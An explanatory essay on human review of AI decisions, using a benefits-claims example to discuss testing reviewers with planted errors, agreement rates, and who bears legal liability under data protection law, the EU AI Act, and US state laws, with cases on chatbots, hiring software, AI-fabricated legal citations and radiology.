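Evidence since 2021 suggests that Green's claim about people is too broad. He cites several places where judges overrode recommendations to release people and detained them instead. But in Dane County, when judges did not see the recommendation, they were more lenient than the algorithm in 195 cases and harsher in 89, and they were more accurate. Green's argument about policy is better supported. If 10% of judges in one city improve on an algorithm's recommendations and 90% do worse, a legislator cannot assume that adding a human will help.

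### When the system is more accurate than the reviewer

Suppose the benefits office's system is right on 95% of claims and an official working alone is right on 85%. The official could still improve decisions by overriding the system, depending on which claims they override.

If the only choice is to award or refuse, either the official or the system must be right whenever they disagree. The official's overrides therefore improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right. Suppose the system is right in 95% of 1,000 cases, and the official overrides 60 of its recommendations and is right in 20. That corrects 20 outcomes but makes 40 correct ones wrong, so accuracy falls to 93%. If the official instead overrides only 15, all because of a doctor's letter that never reached the system, and is right in 12, accuracy rises to 95.9%, even though the official is still the weaker judge overall.

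The office could therefore advise officials to override mainly when they have evidence the system lacked or recognise one of its known errors, and to be wary of overriding on a general impression. This should be advice rather than a ban, because an official who may disagree only on listed grounds might not have the authority the law expects.

Reviewers may also pay less attention as a system improves. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an earlier experiment with recruiters, found that those who got lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance, especially the experienced ones. An office shouldn't buy a worse system for this reason, but it should test its officials again after buying a better one.

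If the official still introduces more errors than they correct, review does not make decisions more accurate, but there may be other reasons to keep it. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability and empathy, neither of which requires the reviewer to be more accurate than the machine.

One such reason is to hear the person affected. The woman with chronic fatigue may want to explain what happened after she walked to the shops, and to know that someone has considered it. An official who is less accurate than the system can still listen to her, but listening is only a courtesy unless the official can act on what she says. She may also mention a fact that the system didn't have, which would make an override more likely to be right.

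Another reason for human review is to apply values. A decision about a hardship payment may have no correct answer for the system to predict. If the office trained the system on past payments, 95% accuracy means only that it closely imitates earlier officials, who may have been too harsh. A person still has to decide whom the fund should help. This reason is strong for discretionary payments and weaker for the woman's claim, where the rules fix most of the conditions. Reviewers may also bring in their own preferences and their employers' interests, as the hiring and lending professionals did. The office should therefore set its priorities openly and leave officials to apply them to unusual cases.

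Review also gives the claimant someone who has to answer for the decision. This reason for review still holds, but it does not always require an override. A head of claims can explain and defend the office's use of a reliable system without changing individual results. Having a reviewer also does not guarantee that anyone feels answerable. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that judges expect less blame for a mistaken decision when an algorithm recommended it.

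These purposes can conflict with accuracy. If the office keeps full human review so that claimants get a hearing, and reviewers correct 20 decisions but make 40 correct ones wrong, some people will wrongly lose money. The office could reduce this harm by having officials talk to everyone facing a refusal and override the system mainly because of what they learn. It cannot drop the review, because the tighter rules on health data apply however accurate the system is.

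### What an agreement rate can show

Managers often judge reviewers by how often they agree with the system, because the software records agreement automatically. Suppose the system is right on 990 of 1,000 claims, and three officials each agree with 99% of its recommendations.

| Official | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Agreement | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
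| A | 10 of 10 | 0 of 990 | 99% | 1,000 |
| B | 5 of 10 | 5 of 990 | 99% | 990 |
| C | 0 of 10 | 10 of 990 | 99% | 980 |

Official A is perfect, B changes nothing overall and C does only harm. Green notes that European and British guidance has treated very frequent agreement with the AI as a sign that a decision is in effect automated. Frequent agreement is a reason to look more closely, but it can't show whether a reviewer helps or harms, because Official A agrees just as often as Official C.

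A comparison with claims where the official cannot see the recommendation is more useful. In Dane County, judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they did not see it and 75.5% when they did, so only about six percentage points reflect its influence. The benefits office could make this comparison by randomly choosing the tenth of its claims that officials decide unaided. If officials' decisions match 80% of the recommendations they can't see and 99% of those they can, the system is influencing many of their decisions. To learn whether it improves their decisions, the office also has to know the right answers.

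### Planting errors

The office can test its officials by creating cases where it knows the right answer. It could borrow the sequence in *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgement in science. The sequence starts by establishing the answer independently and keeping a verified copy. The tester then introduces one known error, and whoever checks the work has to show where it goes wrong, with quoted evidence. The protocol comes from a chemistry case and, according to the paper, would need validation with clinical cases for use in patient care.

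The benefits office could run the test with closed claims. Two experienced officials and the medical adviser would separately decide some of these claims without seeing a recommendation, and the office would keep the ones on which they agree. It would then copy those claims, change the names, and give each copy a wrong recommendation, such as one based on a misread date. The copies would go into the ordinary queue, with the software blocking any letters or payments. Officials would know that the office runs tests, but not which claims are tests.

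Planting five errors a week would give 40 in eight weeks. With 400 real claims a week and about 20 real errors among them, this would raise the error rate officials see only from about 5% to about 6%, so the test would avoid the unusually high error rate of the mammography experiment.

Suppose the officials catch 12 of the 40 errors, or 30%. Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions, gives a 95% interval of about 18% to 45%. If the office repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true catch rate. So the officials might catch fewer than one error in five or nearly half, but they almost certainly don't catch most. If the test included 160 errors and they caught 48, the rate would still be 30%, but the interval would narrow to about 23% to 38%.

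As with the unaided claims, this is enough to judge the team but not its six members, because each would see only six or seven errors. Even if two officials each saw 40 errors and one caught 12 while the other caught 18, the difference could easily be luck.

The interval also accounts only for chance, so it cannot correct for planted errors that are easier to spot than real ones. If every planted error is a wrong name on the first page, the officials will score well even if they often miss real errors. The office should copy a mix of errors from its own files, including some that require medical knowledge to spot, some that require knowledge of the software, and some that consist of a missing letter. It should plant wrong awards as well as wrong refusals, and report the catch rate for each kind. The test still leaves out the claims on which the experts could not agree, which are probably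 the hardest.

*Known Good, Known Bad* also compares neutral conditions with an explicit audit. The office could give officials a second set of claims and tell them to look for errors. If they catch 80% of the errors when warned but 30% in ordinary work, they know enough to find them, and more time or a smaller caseload would probably help more than more training. If they catch 30% both times, they may need training, or the file may not contain the information they need.

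Officials' confidence is a poor substitute for testing whether their review improves decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a new display that helped people find errors in an AI agent's work faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their final accuracy.

### Wrong overrides and unequal treatment

The test also needs correct recommendations, with answers verified by the same experts, because an official could catch every planted error by rejecting every recommendation. Suppose the office adds 160 correct recommendations and the officials wrongly override eight, or 5%, with an interval of about 2.6% to 9.6%. In 1,000 claims with 50 errors, they would correct about 15 outcomes and make about 48 others wrong. Even at the favourable end of both intervals, they would correct 23 and make 24 wrong. The office should also check that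 each justified override led to the right outcome.

Overall rates can hide differences between groups of claimants and between kinds of condition. To test for bias directly, the office could show half the officials a claim under a woman's name and the other half the same claim under a man's. It should also test claims where the recommendation is correct, since officials may be more likely to overturn a sound award to one group than to another.

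Such comparisons need many cases. If the 40 planted errors were split evenly and officials caught eight of 20 in men's claims but four of 20 in women's, chance could easily explain the gap. The office would need about 80 errors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between catch rates of 40% and 20%. A small office could run the test with others that use the same system.

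Officials should see their results, because people can hardly learn when to override the AI without knowing whether they or the AI had been right. The hiring and lending professionals complained that nobody told them this. The office can then use the missed errors in training, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends for cases known to be wrong. It should keep the scores out of performance appraisals, or officials might reject more recommendations just to avoid missing a planted error.

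The office should decide before the test what it will do if the result is bad. It might require officials to correct more outcomes than they make worse, and to catch at least half of the wrongful refusals. If they fail, it could give them more time or better information and test again. It should also set the deadline for that second test in advance, or the system may stay in use for years while the office keeps trying to improve the review.

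## What the organisation and the AI supplier answer for

Suppose the official on claim 4471 had missed the misread date and refused the benefit. The woman wins her appeal five months later and gets the arrears, but by then she has paid £150 in overdraft charges and spent the winter afraid of losing her flat. The official's name is on the file, but if anyone owes her compensation, it is normally the benefits office or the company that supplied the software.

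### Why naming a reviewer does not move responsibility

Data protection law places its main duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are used. The office chose to use the system on disability claims, so it must follow the rules and be able to show that it did. An official who reviews a file for the office does not become the controller.

In *GP v juris* (2024), the EU Court of Justice held that a controller cannot escape liability merely by showing that someone acting under its authority made the mistake. A German lawyer had told juris, a legal database company, to stop sending him marketing, but the company sent him more and argued that an employee had failed to follow its instructions. If that defence were enough, people would often have nobody to claim from.

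In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the EU Court of Justice held that a regulator may fine a company without first attributing the breach to a particular person. The company is liable for breaches by anyone acting for it in the course of its business, but only if the breach was intentional or negligent.

UK courts may take these rulings into account but do not have to follow them. In many other claims, vicarious liability has a similar effect in British law. It makes an employer answer for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even if its managers did nothing wrong.

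Naming a reviewer can strengthen the case against the office. If the official named on the file never took the training, the claimant has good evidence that the office gave the job to the wrong person. The office should still record the name, because without it the office may be unable to prove that anyone reviewed the claim.

### What each law demands, and the price of a breach

National data protection authorities can fine a controller that breaches Article 22 of the GDPR up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In the UK, the ICO enforces the equivalent rules, with a maximum fine of £17.5 million or 4% of turnover, again whichever is higher.

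A benefits office may have more to fear from an order to stop using the system than from a fine. EU countries can exempt public bodies from GDPR fines, and since 2022 the ICO has mostly reprimanded public bodies, keeping fines for the most serious cases. Such an order would leave the office with 400 claims a week and officials who may be out of practice at deciding them without the system.

Under the AI Act, the office is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Besides appointing suitable reviewers, it must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell claimants that it uses the system in decisions about them. According to the text of Article 26 published by the European Commission, if the office has reason to think the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions,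 it must suspend use of the system and inform the supplier and the authorities.

National market surveillance authorities will enforce these duties. The maximum fine for both deployers and providers is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For practices the Act bans outright, the maximum is €35 million or 7%, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a supplier with a turnover of €10 million could be fined at most €300,000 for breaching its duties on a high-risk system. Each country decides to what extent it fines its public bodies.

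Some systems will not have to meet these duties for years. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed the high-risk rules, generally exempts systems already on the market when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. A bank could keep an old credit-scoring system outside the rules by leaving its design unchanged. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, so a claimant in an EU country may wait almost four years for protection that is already in law.

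California's SB 947 puts all its duties on employers, including public ones, and none on the software supplier. The Labor Commissioner can investigate, issue citations and sue, and public prosecutors can also sue. According to the final text on GovBuddy, the civil penalty is $500 per violation. An employer that dismissed 40 people without the required review would owe $20,000 if each dismissal counted as one violation, which is probably less than proper reviews would cost over a few years. But in court, the state can also seek punitive damages and attorney's fees.

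Dismissed workers cannot sue directly under the Act. Earlier versions let them claim damages, as the digests on CalMatters show, but the legislature removed that right. According to the National Law Review, some workers will probably try to use the Private Attorneys General Act instead, which lets employees pursue certain Labor Code penalties on the state's behalf. Unions can agree to waive SB 947 in a collective agreement if it sets pay and conditions and protects workers from algorithmic management.

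The final text contains what looks like a drafting mistake. Its rule on the burden of proof applies once someone shows that the employer used a system in a "disciplinary or deactivation decision". The legislature removed deactivation from the rest of the Act but seems to have missed this sentence, where it presumably meant to replace the word with "termination". An employer that has dismissed someone will probably argue that it therefore has nothing to prove, but the argument is weak because the same sentence later mentions termination.

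In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce SB 26-189. Violations count as deceptive trade practices and carry fines of up to $20,000 each, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). A landlord who failed to give 500 rejected tenants the required notice could be fined up to $10 million if each failure counted as a violation. California's penalty for 500 violations would be $250,000.

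The Colorado attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a problem, but not if the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly, and this duty ends in 2030. Companies must keep records for three years, so investigators have something to examine. But the Colorado General Assembly gave the attorney general's department only $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. With so little staff, the department will probably pursue only the worst cases.

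| | GDPR and UK GDPR | EU AI Act | California SB 947 | Colorado SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who answers for the review** | Controller | Deployer | Employer | Deployer |
| **Who enforces** | National data protection authorities; the ICO in the UK | National market surveillance authorities | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors | Attorney general |
| **Maximum penalty** | €20 million or 4% of turnover; £17.5 million or 4% in the UK | €15 million or 3% of turnover | $500 per violation, with punitive damages possible in court | $20,000 per violation |
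| **Can the person claim money under this law?** | Yes, for damage caused by the breach | No | Not directly | No, but existing claims such as discrimination remain |

### What the supplier owes the reviewer

Under the AI Act, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, and supply instructions that explain its capabilities, its limitations and the oversight it needs. The deployer must find suitable people and give them training, authority and support. The office therefore has to train R. Shah itself, but it usually depends on the provider to change the software.

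Suppose the provider's tests had shown that the system confuses days and months, but the provider left this out of the instructions and designed a screen that displays only the system's timeline. The provider would then be mainly at fault, because it hid a known error and made it harder to catch. The office could not have trained its officials to look for an error it did not know about.

The office's position changes once an official notices the problem. If the office has 30 reports of wrong dates by June and carries on as before, it can't blame the provider for the refusals it sends in July. It also can't excuse a failure to open the original letters by pointing to the instructions, since an official should read the evidence anyway.

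Now suppose the provider described the date error on the first page of its instructions and built a button that opens the original letter, but the office never passed on the instructions and assigned the claims to an official with no training. The office is at fault, because the provider did its part and the official did not choose to go without training.

The Digital Omnibus did not change Article 26 of the AI Act, so the stricter requirements for reviewers remain. An office might overlook this because the amendment weakened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Organisations now have to "take measures to support" their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee any particular level of it.

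Often both the provider and the office will have failed. For example, the provider might mention date errors only once, on page 94 of a manual, and the office might train nobody to read it. An authority could then fine each of them for its own breach. An office that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or turns an ordinary chatbot into a tool for deciding claims, becomes its provider and must meet the provider's duties as well.

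The European Parliament and Council have now made clear that the original provider in such cases must give the new provider technical documentation, access for testing, and information on known limitations and failure modes. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. Many suppliers of general tools will surely add this restriction to their terms.

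The firm that sells claims software may depend on another company's language model. The firm, as provider, and the model company must agree in writing on the information and technical access the firm needs, and since the Omnibus either can be fined for failing to do so. The official who uses the software depends on this agreement, because the firm cannot warn the office about errors the model company never disclosed. The requirement does not cover free and open-source components unless they are general-purpose AI models. The Act still applies to a provider that gives away a finished high-risk system under an open-source licence, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms.

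Under data protection law, a software supplier that handles claimants' data on the office's instructions is usually a "processor", with far fewer duties than the office, which is the "controller". The office must choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees, and it answers to the claimant for the decision. If the screen hid the system's limits, the claimant can still bring a complaint against the office, which may have a good complaint of its own against the supplier.

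### Who compensates the person

The woman's appeal gets her the arrears but not the £150 or anything for her months of worry. She could claim for those under Article 82 of the GDPR or its UK equivalent, which entitles people to compensation for damage, including distress, caused by a breach. The Court of Justice held in a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service that a breach alone is not enough, so she would have to show that she suffered damage and that the breach caused it.

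The legal outcome then depends heavily on how the office went wrong. If the official clicked "refuse" without reading anything, the office made a solely automated decision using health data, almost certainly without meeting the conditions for one. If the official read everything carefully and made an honest mistake about the medical evidence, there may be no breach of data protection law, even though the woman lost the same amount. She could still argue that filing a September letter under April breached the office's duty to keep personal data accurate. DWP also has a discretionary scheme for people harmed by its maladministration, but she would have no right to a payment.

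If several organisations are responsible for the same damage under Article 82, the claimant can claim full compensation from any one of them, so she doesn't have to work out whose software misread the letter. The organisations then divide the cost among themselves. But a processor is liable only if it broke a legal duty specific to processors or went against the controller's lawful instructions.

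The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes suppliers easier to sue. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect even if nobody was careless. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to govern older products.

A human reviewer does not shield the supplier from liability either. If defective hospital software recommends ten times the right dose of a drug and a doctor approves it, the injured patient can claim from the software's manufacturer. The doctor's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, although the manufacturer may try to recover part of it from the hospital.

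Patients will also find it easier to prove their case. A court can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely.

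The directive will do little for people refused benefits, loans or jobs. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, and discrimination or a breach of privacy is not enough on its own. The woman could not use it to recover her overdraft charges. If the refusal had caused a diagnosed depressive illness, she might have an argument, but she would have to show that the defect caused the illness and that a claims system can count as unsafe under the directive.

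EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Their remaining choices include whether to let a manufacturer defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect when it released the product. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company and may have to use the older national law in the meantime. The UK is outside the directive, and its 1987 Act leaves it unclear whether software alone is a product.

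A second proposal would have helped with some of the cases that the directive leaves out. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, covered claims based on fault and would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally withdrew it that October. Someone who loses money because of a careless deployer therefore still depends on ordinary national rules, and usually has to prove what happened inside a system they have never seen.

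### A chatbot and a hiring tool

Two North American cases show how courts treat a company that tries to avoid responsibility for a decision or statement made by software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could travel first and apply for the discount within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

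Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one page of the site more than another. It ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

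Moffatt's case was a small claim that involved no reviewer, and the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. But if a company answers for what its software tells customers when no employee has read it, having an employee approve the message can hardly reduce its responsibility. The result seems to conflict with the Australian ruling on Joseph Pintarich, who could not hold the tax office to a letter that its officer had never read, but the legal questions were different. Pintarich wanted the court to treat the letter as a binding decision to cancel his interest charges, while Moffatt claimed damages for information given carelessly.

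In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, a job applicant sued the supplier of hiring software but not the employers that used it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and they all rejected him. According to his complaint, one rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

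Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024 the federal judge, Rita Lin, let much of the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. American discrimination law covers an employer's agents, and Mobley alleged that employers had let Workday reject candidates, a traditional part of hiring. Lin distinguished that role from supplying a spreadsheet, which an employer uses to sort candidates by its own rules. She rejected the separate argument that Workday was an employment agency, on the grounds that it did not find workers for employers.

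In May 2025 the judge let the age discrimination claim proceed provisionally as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the relevant period, so the group could be very large. In July 2025 she extended the action to applicants whom employers had assessed with HiredScore, a product Workday had bought. None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates, and Workday can ask the court to break up the group after both sides have exchanged evidence.

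Under the agent theory, employers remain liable for their own hiring decisions, but rejected applicants can also sue the supplier. This gives suppliers a good reason to care how their customers' reviewers work. A supplier can more plausibly say that it only provided a tool if recruiters really read the applications and often depart from the ranking. That claim weakens if recruiters reject everyone whom the software ranks low, because the supplier then begins to appear responsible for the rejections.

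An applicant has to know the supplier's name before suing it. After an adverse decision, Colorado companies must provide a way to request the system's name, version number and developer. An earlier version of SB 947 would also have given workers the supplier's name and copies of any impact assessments, according to a June 2026 analysis for the California Legislature. The final law entitles them only to a description of their own data.

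### What a contract can shift

A contract between the office and its supplier can settle which of them finally pays, but it cannot take away the claimant's rights, because she never signed it. Even if the contract makes the supplier responsible for "all decisions", she can still claim from the office, which must then try to recover the money from the supplier.

The office may not recover much from the supplier. Suppose the office pays £200,000 a year for the system, and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees. The date error affects 3,000 claims, and reopening them and compensating people costs £500,000. Even if the error was entirely the supplier's fault, the office must cover the remaining £300,000. The limit would bind the office, but a manufacturer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person under the Product Liability Directive.

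Statutory duties are also hard to pass on. Under the AI Act, the deployer has to appoint competent reviewers, so an office cannot comply just by getting its supplier to promise that they are competent. A narrow exception applies when a company puts its own name on someone else's high-risk system. That company would normally become the provider, but the two companies can agree to allocate the duties differently. Courts in some countries also refuse to enforce promises to pay someone else's fines.

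Colorado goes further with indemnity clauses, in which one party promises to cover another's liability. When someone sues over discrimination in a decision that a covered system influenced, the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer. Suppose a landlord uses a screening tool as its developer intended, the tool unlawfully disadvantages disabled applicants, and a court awards one of them $100,000. If the court assigns 70% of the fault to the landlord for ignoring obvious warning signs and 30% to the developer, the developer's share is $30,000.

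A powerful developer might try to avoid paying that $30,000 with a contract clause that makes every landlord cover the developer's losses. The Colorado General Assembly's Act voids such a clause to the extent that it protects a company from paying for its own part in the discrimination. A large landlord could not shift its $70,000 onto a small developer either. Because each company pays its own share, each has a reason to prevent the harm.

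The ban covers only damages for discrimination, so the two companies can still agree on who pays for downtime or a data breach. Both may also take out insurance. A developer can rely on an indemnity if the customer used the tool in a way that the developer never intended or advertised, for instance if the landlord used the tenant score to choose employees. This exception applies only if the developer gave the customer the documentation that the Act requires, including the tool's known limitations.

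Dividing fault can leave the applicant without full compensation. Colorado's Act does not itself make each company liable for the whole amount, though other law may. If no other law does and the developer goes bankrupt, the applicant could lose the $30,000. Someone claiming under the GDPR could recover the whole amount from any responsible company that is still solvent.

The benefits office should use its contract to get what its reviewers need. The contract should require the supplier to disclose known errors before the system goes live and report new ones within days. The supplier should also have to give notice before changing the model, keep the original documents one click away, and let officials enter any outcome the law allows. The office should ask for a higher limit on liability for errors that the supplier knew about and did not disclose. It should also ask for proof of insurance,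 because a company with £40,000 in the bank would probably be unable to pay a £500,000 claim without it.

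## What the individual reviewer answers for

The benefits office or its supplier would normally pay for a mistake by R. Shah, but some other reviewers of AI output face more personal risk. Courts fine lawyers for filing citations that AI invented, and patients can sue doctors who follow bad AI advice or ignore good AI advice.

### Lawyers who sign court filings

Personal responsibility is clearest for a lawyer who signs a court filing. The lawyer knows the law, can refuse to sign, and can look up a citation in a few minutes, so they rarely have a good excuse for citing a case that doesn't exist.

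The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023. A lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and it invented several court decisions. When the court asked for copies, he went back to ChatGPT for them. A colleague had signed the filing without checking the research. The judge imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm.

The leading English ruling, the High Court of Justice's *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), covers two cases. In one, a trainee barrister cited five non-existent decisions in a housing claim against a London council. She denied using AI, and the court never established where the citations came from. In the other, a solicitor relied on legal research that his own client had done with AI tools. Of the 45 citations, 18 were to cases that do not exist, including one that bore the name of the judge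 hearing the application.

The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against an authoritative source, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. A lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research has the same duty, as they would if a trainee had done the work. The client in the second case accepted the blame, but this did not excuse his solicitor.

In the housing case, the judges assigned responsibility according to what each person knew and could do. They found a paralegal "not at fault in any way", because she had passed the council's questions on to the barrister and her supervising solicitor, and had followed the solicitor's instructions. The court referred the solicitor to his regulator because he had done too little after the council sent him a clear letter saying the cited cases did not exist. The barrister had either cited fake cases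 deliberately or used AI and lied about it. Either would be contempt of court, which carries up to two years in prison. The judges decided not to start contempt proceedings against her, partly because she was very junior and the people who trained and supervised her might also have failed. They referred her to her regulator and asked it to examine her supervision as well.

Some recent penalties have been much heavier than the one in *Mata*. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York lawyer whose brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. In February 2026 the judge entered judgment against his client, and in October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs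 to LSO* (2026) reports that an Ontario lawyer must pay the regulator C$31,150 in costs, which an expert called the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal.

Lawyers cannot avoid the duty by letting someone else file for them. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* reports on a lawyer who let others use his court login to file papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised. The court held that he had abandoned duties he could not delegate. But a lack of time may reduce the penalty. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over invented authorities in a brief, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two of them. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

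California has made some of these duties law in SB 574, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), a lawyer may not delegate the practice of law to generative AI. A lawyer who uses it for assistance must take reasonable steps to verify its output and correct any errors, and must disclose its use to the court in every document submitted. The Act does not define "delegate". A lawyer who has AI draft a whole brief, then checks and rewrites it, has probably used it only for assistance, but a court may have to decide.

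The rule on citations is stricter. A responsible lawyer must have "personally verified" every citation in a court filing, whether or not it came from AI, so a careful assistant's check is not enough. The lawyer usually has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing before a court can impose a penalty, and the law firm normally shares responsibility. The court cannot impose a monetary penalty on a client for the lawyer's unverified citation. SB 574 also bars arbitrators, who decide disputes outside court, from delegating any part of their decision-making to generative AI. SB 574 should take effect on 1 January 2027 under California's general rule for new laws.

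### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

A doctor's responsibility is harder to judge, because no database can confirm that a faint shadow on a scan is a tumour. A patient who sues for negligence generally has to prove that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury. The two sides often dispute the breach, which depends on what a reasonably careful doctor would have done in the circumstances. In England, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did and that opinion withstands logical scrutiny.

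Whether a doctor who follows wrong AI advice is negligent depends on how carefully the doctor checked it. If the AI recommends penicillin and the patient's record lists a penicillin allergy, the recommendation is no defence, because a careful doctor would have checked the record. If the recommendation was plausible and the doctor examined the evidence properly, the doctor may have done nothing wrong, even though the patient was harmed.

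The same test applies to a doctor who rejects advice that turns out to be right. A radiologist may have acted carefully if they looked again at the area the AI marked and had a sound reason to think it was harmless, but probably not if they dismissed the alert without looking.

Jurors know how the case ended and whether the reviewer or the AI was right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment on how this affects their judgement. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two invented lawsuits, one over a radiologist who missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and the other over a radiologist who missed an abnormality in a patient's chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions. One did not mention AI, and the others varied whether the AI had found the problem and whether participants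 learned how often it made mistakes.

In the brain case, the radiologist missed the bleed in all three scenarios. Just over 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it. The AI's correct finding therefore counted heavily against the radiologist.

The jurors' judgment may be reasonable. An alert is a reason to look again, and a radiologist who overlooks a bleed after an alert has missed more evidence than one who had no alert. But the jurors could not know how many false alerts the radiologist had rightly rejected that month. Information about the AI's errors made jurors more lenient. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, the share siding with the patient fell from half to a third once jurors learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong.

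The way the radiologist worked also affected the verdict. In a follow-up with 282 mock jurors, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the AI always flagged the bleed and the radiologist always missed it. 74.7% of the jurors sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it. The experiment measured blame, not whether reading twice catches more bleeds. But jurors seem to blame a radiologist less for a mistake made after an independent judgement, and a benefits office could ask officials to record a provisional view before they see the AI's recommendation.

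Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) studied treatment instead of scans in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Each participant read about a cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

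| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard** | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| **Unusual** | 5.16 | 4.74 |

On average, the American participants rated the doctor's decision about 0.4 points more reasonable if the AI had recommended it, whichever dose the doctor gave. An American experiment from March 2020 with the same scenario, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had found a similar pattern. The German physicians' ratings matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. These physicians also rated the unusual dose more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, but the AI's support made no significant difference for the standard dose.

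Agreeing with the AI therefore seems to be the safer choice for a doctor who fears a lawsuit. This is useful if the AI is right, but it also gives doctors a reason to accept a false alarm and order unnecessary treatment. The evidence comes from people who read short, invented cases. Real jurors hear witnesses and argue with one another, so the effect in court could be larger or smaller.

### Employees who review for an employer

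R. Shah also checks AI output, but the woman would find it very hard to sue Shah for a careless mistake. In the 1980s case *Jones v Department of Employment*, the English Court of Appeal held that an officer deciding an unemployment benefit claim owed no duty of care in negligence to the claimant, whose remedy was to appeal.

Some employees owe such a duty, but claimants usually sue the employer because it has more money. In 1957 the House of Lords let an employer recover compensation from the careless employee who had caused the injury. British insurers later agreed not to use this right unless the employee had colluded or acted wilfully. However, an official who knowingly refused a valid claim out of spite could be personally liable for abusing a public office.

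The more realistic risk for Shah is discipline. The office could require more training, issue a formal warning or, in a serious case, dismiss Shah. The woman doesn't have to prove anything in court for the office to take these steps, and she may never hear about them.

California made the same distinction on a single day. Under SB 574, a lawyer who does not verify a citation can face a personal penalty, while SB 947 penalises only the employer if nobody properly corroborates a dismissal. Responsibility within companies is less clearly divided. ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) cites an OECD survey in which two-thirds of managers worried about how algorithmic management affects workers, particularly because it was unclear who was accountable for wrong decisions.

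Making employees personally liable might encourage some of them to read more carefully. But unlike a lawyer, who can turn down work, charge for the time it takes and buy insurance, a benefits official has little control over how many claims arrive. If officials could lose their savings over any mistake, it would be sensible for them to look for another job.

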